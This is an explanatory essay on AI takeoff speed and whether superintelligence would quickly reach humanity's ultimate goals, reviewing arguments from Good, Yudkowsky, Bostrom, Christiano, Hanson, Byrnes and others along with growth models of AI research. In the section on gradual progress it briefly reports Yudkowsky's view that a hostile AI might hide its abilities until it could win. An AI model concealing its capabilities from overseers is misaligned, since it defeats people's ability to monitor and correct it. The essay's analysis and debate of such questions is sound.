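# Would superintelligence quickly achieve humanity's ultimate goals? The case for a fast transition and its critics

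## The claim and the steps it depends on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many researchers and AI company leaders expect it to arrive soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as capable people. Some of them also expect superintelligence to end disease, make material goods abundant, or start the settlement of space, in years rather than the centuries unaided humans would need. The strongest form of the claim is that humanity will reach its final goals, whatever those turn out to be, within years of superintelligence arriving.

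Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the outlook behind this claim as a set of three beliefs. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback will dramatically speed up AI progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams, a philosopher, doubts the speed and scale in all three but thinks the direction is right. He grants that the people who hold this outlook include AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records. The belief that superintelligence would quickly achieve humanity's ultimate goals goes beyond these three and needs its own argument.

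### From Good's last invention to Altman's takeoff

The idea goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

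Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge (1993) included the condition when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but some popular retellings, such as Gizmodo's, omit it. Without that condition, the machine might still be the last human invention, because humans could lose control of it. Good's sentence also does not specify how long the machine's own inventions would take. He thought the machine itself would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023.

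Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, spent the late 1990s urging its development. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a mailing-list post announcing his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The essay included a calculation that Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are now AIs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so the number of doublings within that time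 has no limit.

The same series can illustrate the effect of a bottleneck, a step that more intelligence does not speed up much and that therefore limits the pace of the whole. Suppose six months of every doubling go into building a chip factory, however fast its designers think. Only the other eighteen months shrink. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in speed, now take about eight years instead of about four. Every doubling after that takes at least six months, so growth is still very fast but no longer goes to infinity on a fixed date.

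Yudkowsky expected few obstacles. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) supposed that the first enhanced humans or artificial minds might take "months or even days" to create the next step up, and that the same would then happen again and again. This led him to the strong claim: "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them." In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped those ends would be "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", by which he meant endless growth in mind and character for every human being, without death. Yudkowsky (2000) reused the passage in *The Singularitarian Principles* but added that this future might be unattainable, most probably because superintelligences would have no particular reason to be fond of people and would break them up for spare atoms.

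In the AI industry, the claim took a shorter form. Fortune recounts that when Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, he planned to solve intelligence first and then apply it to every other problem. IBTimes UK reported that he compared the effort to the Apollo programme. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described the mission more soberly as finding answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence. In these statements, intelligence comes first and the rest follows, with no deadline given for the rest.

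Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave dates in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and with those two and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". He imagined that the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Good governance is a large condition, and the first step in Altman's plan is to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. He also thought that life in the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. This seems at odds with humanity reaching its final goals, unless people had already reached some of them.

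### What would count as an ultimate goal

An ultimate goal is something people want for its own sake, as the end point of human effort. Writers on superintelligence have several different goals in mind, and how long each would take to achieve depends on very different facts.

The end of disease and ageing is the most familiar candidate. Company leaders make their most concrete forecasts about it, such as those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei for medicine. It depends on biology and on how fast researchers can test treatments in living people. Material abundance, which is central to Altman's vision, depends on energy, mines and factories. Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having nearly every technological capability that physics allows. It is a stranger goal, because few people want capabilities for their own sake, but reaching it would give people the means to achieve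 most other things.

However intelligent a system is, the speed of light limits how fast it can settle space. The nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light-years away, and the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. A superintelligence could send out the first ships within years, but it could not settle the galaxy in that time. For this goal, "within years" can only mean beginning settlement, and "beginning" is the word Altman used.

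The last goal on the list is the best possible future, which Yudkowsky calls the Grand Prize. Nobody has specified what it would be, and it is much harder to say what evidence would show that we had reached it than what would show that ageing had stopped. So a good argument that AI will cure most cancers by some date only slightly supports the strong claim, which covers the whole list.

### Two stretches of time

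The claim is about how long two steps would take, from AGI to superintelligence and then from superintelligence to humanity's ultimate goals. The first depends mostly on AI research, much of which happens on computers. The second depends on laboratory work, construction, medical trials, power generation and legislation, so evidence that the first would be quick is only weak evidence about how long the second would take.

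Much of the early argument concerned the first duration. The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it at length. He expected AI to get stuck below human level until it understood its own design, and then to pass through the human range in "a sharp snap upwards". If it did stall at human level, he thought the stall would last at most ten years. He addressed the second duration only briefly in that answer, saying that the snap would end at an intelligence "sufficient for rapid infrastructure".

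Where the first stretch ends and the second begins depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. By definition, then, it can do a research field's decade of work in about a year, which moves much of the second stretch into the first. If a system only has to beat the best individual at each task, superintelligence will arrive earlier, but the wait for results afterward will be longer.

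Genewein and colleagues write that even a superintelligence that clears the higher bar would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They do not treat it as certain that such a system could cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres, which are swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light.

### Measuring takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, though some writers measure it by effects on the world instead. People define "fast" and "slow" so differently that the same forecast can be called both.

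Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff speed in clock time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for arguing that the change will be gradual, proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, would involve by far the fastest growth in history.

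AI Impacts, a research group, applied the test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a period with sparse records. Since then, acceleration has generally been gradual. One objection is that output may be a late signal. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant imagines US output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven. An observer would recognise a new mode of growth only at the end of the second doubling, when the point of no return could be long past.

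The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) uses as a baseline the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many "years of progress" at the old pace each calendar year would bring. Other forecasts are easy to convert into this unit. The century in a decade that Williams mentions is ten years of progress per year. Altman speculates in his essay about a decade of research in a year, or in a month, which would be ten or 120 years of progress per year.

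| Whose measure | What it counts | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Clock time from AGI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | Doublings of world output | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes first |
| Cotra | Years of progress in physical technology per calendar year | An unrecognisable world within years of automated science | Centuries of progress within months, weeks or days, once AI has improved itself |

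Cotra sketches three pictures of what follows automated science. In the fast one, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but molecular nanotechnology, emulated brains and near-light-speed spacecraft, which would take humans centuries to develop, then take months or less. In the slow picture, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this requires machines to take over the whole physical supply chain that AI runs on. People would see signs of this in the physical world before AI fully automated science, and the world would still become unrecognisable within years. In the third picture, there is no takeoff, and AI makes research modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down.

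Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about extinction from AI hold the third view. They may expect AGI very soon but still expect the physical world to change slowly, which would explain how people with similar dates for AGI can disagree so sharply about what to do. If change is fast enough to turn a six-month lead in AI into a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others. She also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer than it is.

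Her unit tracks the frontier of technology, so it is a better measure for the strong claim than clock time, but it doesn't measure whether the goal has been reached. A drug that halts ageing counts as progress as soon as it works in a laboratory, even though ageing ends only when people everywhere can get the drug.

### The chain and its arithmetic

Put together, the claim that starts from AGI needs all of the following to hold.

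1. Superintelligence follows AGI within a few years.
2. Superintelligence soon works out the technology that the goal requires.
3. Factories, power supplies, hospitals and governments soon turn that technology into a changed world.
4. The changed world contains the goal. Technology must be able to deliver it, and people must be able to settle what it is.
5. Throughout, the AI systems pursue aims that people intend. This is Good's condition about docility in modern terms.

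Someone who starts the clock at superintelligence can drop the first item and keep the other four.

When the steps happen in sequence, their durations add up. If step 1 takes two years, step 2 three and step 3 fifteen, the total is twenty years, and making the first two instantaneous saves only five. The steps can overlap, since builders can pour concrete before the last design is ready, but the whole process still takes at least as long as its slowest step.

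Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding and that they are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% per step it is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%. For the chance of all five to reach 50%, each step needs a chance of about 87%. So someone can have good reasons to think each step likely and still have to conclude that all five together are unlikely.

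This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they may share causes. For example, there might be two equally probable kinds of world. In one, intelligence can substitute for almost anything, good simulations replace slow experiments, and each step has a 98% chance of holding. In the other, physical and political obstacles are harder to overcome, and each step has a 62% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but all five hold about 90% of the time in the first world and 9% in the second, so the overall probability is about 50%, compared with the earlier 33%. If a single unknown fact decided all five steps, the overall probability would be 80%.

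The steps can also be negatively correlated. A very quick transition to superintelligence leaves less time to get alignment right, and it may frighten governments into deliberately slowing step 3. In that case even 33% is too high. The number of steps is also partly a choice. A sceptic can lower the product by splitting one step in two and calling each half 80% likely. Some goals, though, can be reached without every step. Millions of copies of an ordinary AGI might cure many diseases before superintelligence exists.

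## Why AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it

Machines have no obvious reason to stop improving when they reach the level of a capable person. Arguments for a short takeoff start from that thought, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others worked most of them out before large language models existed. Some are reasons to expect far more effort to go into improving AI once AI can do the work itself. Others are reasons to expect each improvement to come more easily. Bostrom combined the two in a formula:

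rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts went through the argument in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group. Bostrom expected design effort to increase as AI neared human level, because success would attract funding. He expected it to increase much faster after "crossover", when most of the effort would start to come from the AI itself.

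### Working the formula

In the simplest case, recalcitrance (how hard the AI is to improve) stays constant, and the effort the AI puts into improving itself is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes eighteen months, so does every later one, and a thousandfold gain, about ten doublings, takes about fifteen years.

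Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to take minutes to years than decades. A takeoff lasting months requires a fall in recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. In his worked example, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit. People keep supplying a steady effort, and the AI adds its own. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

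He took the 1/I from Moore's law. If a steady research effort doubles computing capacity every eighteen months, each added unit must take less and less effort, since a doubling from 1,000 adds a thousand times as many units as a doubling from 1. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad answers that the effort was never steady. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so that only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. He also denies that intelligence doubles whenever hardware capacity does. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

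### The assumption in Yudkowsky's series

Yudkowsky's early sum (two years, one year, six months and so on) reaches infinite speed after four years because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, two subjective years. The economist Robin Hanson objected at once that computing power isn't the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for keeping the two years constant (preserved in Lorrey, 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*). Two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, agreed that the endlessly constant doubling time "is not justified". He had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback.

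Yudkowsky's total of four years assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes k times as much thinking as the one before, while the thinkers run twice as fast, it takes k/2 times as long. With a first doubling of two years and k below 2, the whole series takes 4/(2 − k) years, which is four years when k = 1 and eight when k = 1.5. At k = 2, every doubling takes two years, so growth is exponential, and above 2 progress slows down. Researchers try to find out whether AI research falls above or below that threshold by estimating r, a number that compares how fast research improves AI with how fast further improvements get harder.

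Thorstad's own figure for chips is well within the range that produces an explosion. The effort needed per doubling rose eighteenfold over 43 years and some 21 doublings, or about 14% per doubling. With k = 1.14, the series adds up to 4.7 years instead of 4, so the growing difficulty of chip research alone would barely have delayed Yudkowsky's explosion. Critics commenting on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper made the related argument that standard models of economic growth already assume ideas get harder to find, yet still predict explosive growth once AI can do most jobs and output can buy more AI. A commenter defending Thorstad accepted that diminishing returns don't settle the question by themselves, but said the paper offers them as one of five reasons for doubt that the other side has to overcome.

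Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a stronger objection to the series, because thinking is the series' only input. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad also gives a useful warning about curves of this shape. In 1960, a famous model extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion.

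### Copies and speed

Each human expert needs decades of training, but a trained AI model is a file, so anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of it. The copies might also think faster than people. Yudkowsky once asked how minds running a million times as fast as ours would affect Moore's law. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he thought it would be odd if they still took a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

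François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, disagreed in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He argued that what a mind achieves depends on its tools, culture and surroundings, and that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He guessed that AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, might make progress fifty times as fast, and that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would help by a factor of five at most.

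Those are guesses, but they show how much the two men agree on. Yudkowsky assumes that bottlenecks of roughly the kind Chollet describes would remove 95% of the extra speed. That would still leave fifty years of AI research in every calendar year, enough for a very short takeoff.

Adding more minds to a problem helps less than one might think. Garry Kasparov once won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech and expects AIs with faster connections to combine their abilities much better. That may be right, but the game is also a reason not to assume that a thousand copies of an AI would be a thousand times as capable as one.

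Of the general arguments, the argument from copying has held up best since large models arrived. A company with a data centre full of chips for training a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Each copy still costs money to run because it uses computing power, and the copies also need chips for their experiments.

### How wide the human range is

AI might cross the human range quickly if all people, from the dullest to the most brilliant, sit close together on a much longer scale of ability. Yudkowsky used genetics to argue that they do. If a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to build the faculty up. He concluded that complex mental machinery has to be common to nearly everyone, and that Einstein had the same kind of brain as his neighbours, with small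 variations.

Chollet drew the opposite lesson from geniuses, arguing that if the brain alone decided what a person could do, people with extreme IQs would have extreme power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself Go from scratch in three days and became far better than any human player. Nobody could have inferred that from how much human Go players differ in skill.

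The three days covered only one training run, however, and chess and Go programs had taken many years to improve from decent amateur to champion level. A commenter made this point under Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay defending sudden takeoff. The commenter estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power had improved Go programs by about two to four standard deviations of human skill, but expected a gain of only about 1.2 for AI in general around the level of the best humans. At that rate, getting three standard deviations beyond the best person alive would take roughly 300 times the computing power. Companies can obtain that much, but they have to pay for it and build it.

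Thorstad goes further and argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance, citing chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. A chart on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows the strength of chess programs, measured in Elo points, rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years. But a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time at any level, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. The same progress is therefore roughly linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nobody has a scale for general intelligence that would settle which kind of measure to use.

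Since large language models appeared, a quick passage through the range of human ability has seemed a less accurate description of AI progress. These models surpassed people at some tasks years earlier than at others, so there has been no single moment when AI passed through the human range. But their slow progress through that range is little evidence of how far ability can extend beyond it.

### What evolution did with small changes

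Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little in the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a mind can grow for a long time with little effect on the world, then cross a threshold after which its effects are large.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a long debate between the two men, sets out Christiano's reply. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring rather than for the ability to do science, so easy gains in that ability could go unused for millions of years. The blog compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap overnight, but only because of the earlier neglect. AI companies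 want useful systems from the start, so they would pick up such gains as they went along.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody selected humans for nuclear engineering either. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit other humans, and those same brains could also build a nuclear plant. On this view, the abilities that make up general intelligence arrive more or less together, and a system with most of them might have only a small part of the practical value of the full set.

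I think Christiano has the better of this exchange.

ChatGPT-like systems were well short of human ability for years, but people still paid for them, and each generation was somewhat more useful than the last. General AI did not go through a long chimpanzee-like stage in which it was useless. There may still be another threshold ahead, such as the ability to run a large project for years without help, and the evolutionary story is some reason to consider that possibility.

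Advanced technology came long after modern human brains evolved. Chollet points out that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, in a language of a few thousand words. Brains have changed little since then, so most of the difference between that child and a rocket engineer comes from accumulated culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. An AI wouldn't have to wait for culture to accumulate, because it could learn from what humans have already written.

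### Unused chips and unread books

Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more capable, to be low partly because a new human-level AI might quickly absorb the internet and become much more capable. If the AI ran on modest hardware, its owners could also buy far more of it. People in the field call such unused resources an overhang.

Grace objected that developers would already have used these resources. An AI that can read very fast will have read most of the internet before it reaches human level, and a project that benefits from cheap hardware will have bought plenty of it. Each overhang also provides only a one-time gain. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

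Grace wrote this in 2014, and the development of large models has mostly supported her view. Developers used enormous numbers of chips to train these models on much of all published text, well before the models could match a capable professional. A sudden jump from idle hardware would now require a different kind of AI that could do much more with the chips companies have already installed.

### One missing idea

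In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether such a jump was likely in a series of blog posts that later became their joint book. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario Hanson doubts, in which a small team finds a big innovation in AI software, the improved AI quickly helps the team find several more, and the team is soon better than the rest of the world combined at key tasks of theft or innovation.

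Hanson thinks that real things, such as organisms and industries, improve through many small contributions. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he compares intelligence to the world economy. Google's software gave it a large lead in its own industry, but that lead was small compared with the whole economy, and he thinks an insight in one area of intelligence would likewise not give an advantage in every other area. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the probability of the sudden scenario at much less than one per cent because it requires three rare things together: advances that come in very large jumps, advances that improve nearly every ability, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long.

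Hanson still expects fairly rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the transition to an economy dominated by AI to take roughly a decade, based on earlier shifts such as the spread of farming and industry.

Yudkowsky's examples are inventions that had no partly working versions. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed aeroplane, and no slightly worse atomic bomb preceded the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Christiano gives a longer list of technologies that improved smoothly, including ships, computers and chess engines. Thorstad grants that a single insight could produce superintelligence but says that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Grace notes that one could say of any unfinished project that a single insight might complete it.

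Large models fit neither side of the 2008 debate well. They came from big companies with huge budgets, their methods spread quickly, and several firms have stayed close in capability, which fits Hanson's view. But a single model can write software, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions, so ability has turned out far less fragmented than he supposed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, also records their disagreement over Cyc, an attempt to build intelligence by entering facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, while Hanson took the other side.

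### Gradual progress can still be quick

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" (2018) argues from the smooth record of past technology that before anyone can build a transformative AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, which would already have large effects. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

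Yudkowsky replied that governments may keep useful AI off the roads and out of other industries, so economic output might barely grow until very late. He also argued that an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it could win, and that progress that looks smooth on the right graph can feel sudden to the people living through it. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The increase from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

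In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano has since raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He gave a simple model in which AI's output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which, with ordinary human growth, is enough to double world output. Takeoff therefore only just counts as slow. If AI's output instead grows fivefold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces a third as much as humans do, and world output falls well short of doubling in the preceding four years.

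A "fast" result therefore requires AI output to grow more than roughly threefold a year, but it doesn't require a special breakthrough. Tom Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten discussed in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, is gradual throughout, yet it has AI going from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Christiano may well be right that progress will be gradual, but the transition could still take years rather than decades.

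### Byrnes and the return of the sudden version

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to future AI, accepts that large language models improve gradually and at great expense, but he thinks they will never become superintelligent. He believes a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered. He takes the human cortex as proof that it exists, because the instructions for a brain must fit in a rather small genome, yet the same design has enabled people to farm, do science and travel into space, none of which our ancestors did on the savannah.

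Byrnes expects that training such an AI from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing power used for the largest models of 2022, perhaps only a single gaming graphics card. Once it does anything impressive, he expects another 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it superintelligent, compared with millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. That would take at most two years, and possibly only a single training run. In Bostrom's terms, forecasters who expect language models to take off assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that effort rises even faster. Byrnes assumes recalcitrance is low, so he expects a sharp takeoff even if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

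Byrnes expects brain-like AI to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence because of how it would learn. Language models gain much of their ability easily by imitating human text, but brain-like AI would have to develop its abilities by itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. He thinks any system that can reach human level that way can keep improving with little extra work. He challenges gradualists to identify an obstacle that would let such a system be impressive yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

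The commenter who did the calculations on Go answered that early versions of the new method would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain, and that closing that gap would take time. Developers would also try these versions on huge clusters first, and would combine them with imitation and existing language models. So somebody would probably have a cruder version automating large parts of AI research in a data centre more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter added that the core of today's language models could be explained in thirty pages, but that it still took many years of work to get from that core to today's models.

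Byrnes expected language models to remain productivity aids, like code editors, but this premise is also open to dispute. A year later, Reed (2026) wrote in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems were starting to build themselves, though he denied that automating AI research is enough for superintelligence. If Reed is right that AI is starting to build itself, it is more likely to help find the missing core. Byrnes considers this irrelevant because he is concerned with what happens after the core is found. In 2025, he estimated that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If he is right, AGI could be decades away, and superintelligence would follow it almost at once.

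## The feedback loop when AI does AI research

In Byrnes's scenario, one missing idea is enough to cause a sudden takeoff without help from AI. Most other forecasts of a short takeoff rely on AI systems doing AI research. A company whose AI can do research has in effect hired more researchers, who build better AI, which then does more and better research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this loop could compress years of progress into months. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. Improved software can be used in research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of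 manufacturing and construction.

The research workforce would become enormous as soon as AI matched expert researchers. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to run models, about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. They divide the first number by the second to get 20 million researchers, with an error of about a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, and that all of the capacity goes to research and none to customers.

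### The growth equation

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Most analyses use an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, which can be measured by how little computing power a system needs to reach a given performance. E is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 0, the same team can keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β and λ are both 1, maintaining that rate requires the team to double in size each time the software doubles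 in quality.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is 1, the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Yudkowsky's series, r = 1 is the case where each doubling of speed takes twice as much thinking as the one before.

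Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that β is 1, so difficulty rises in proportion to the level already reached. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the last. The second takes 4.2 months, the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. A thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, takes just under 20 months at r = 1.5, five years at r = 1, and ten years at r = 0.8.

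The infinite sum is unrealistic. In the fast series, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes, too little time for AI researchers to run a serious experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows where those limits are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. That equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. In the example with r = 1.5, a millionfold gain takes about 20 months, so an explosion could be finite and still very large.

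### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared research effort with the resulting gains in software efficiency in three subfields of AI. They measured effort mainly by counting published papers, and took the gains from earlier estimates of the average rate of progress. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fitted the data.

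Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% credible interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7) span the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these beside other published figures, including an earlier estimate of only 0.83 for computer chess. Chess has unusually good data, but it is a much narrower problem than building a general AI.

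Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They estimate that software improvements now halve the computing power needed for training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

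A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic, but hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still about right even though the data can't determine each exponent separately. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With the same r but λ reduced to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the unrealistic λ doesn't matter much.

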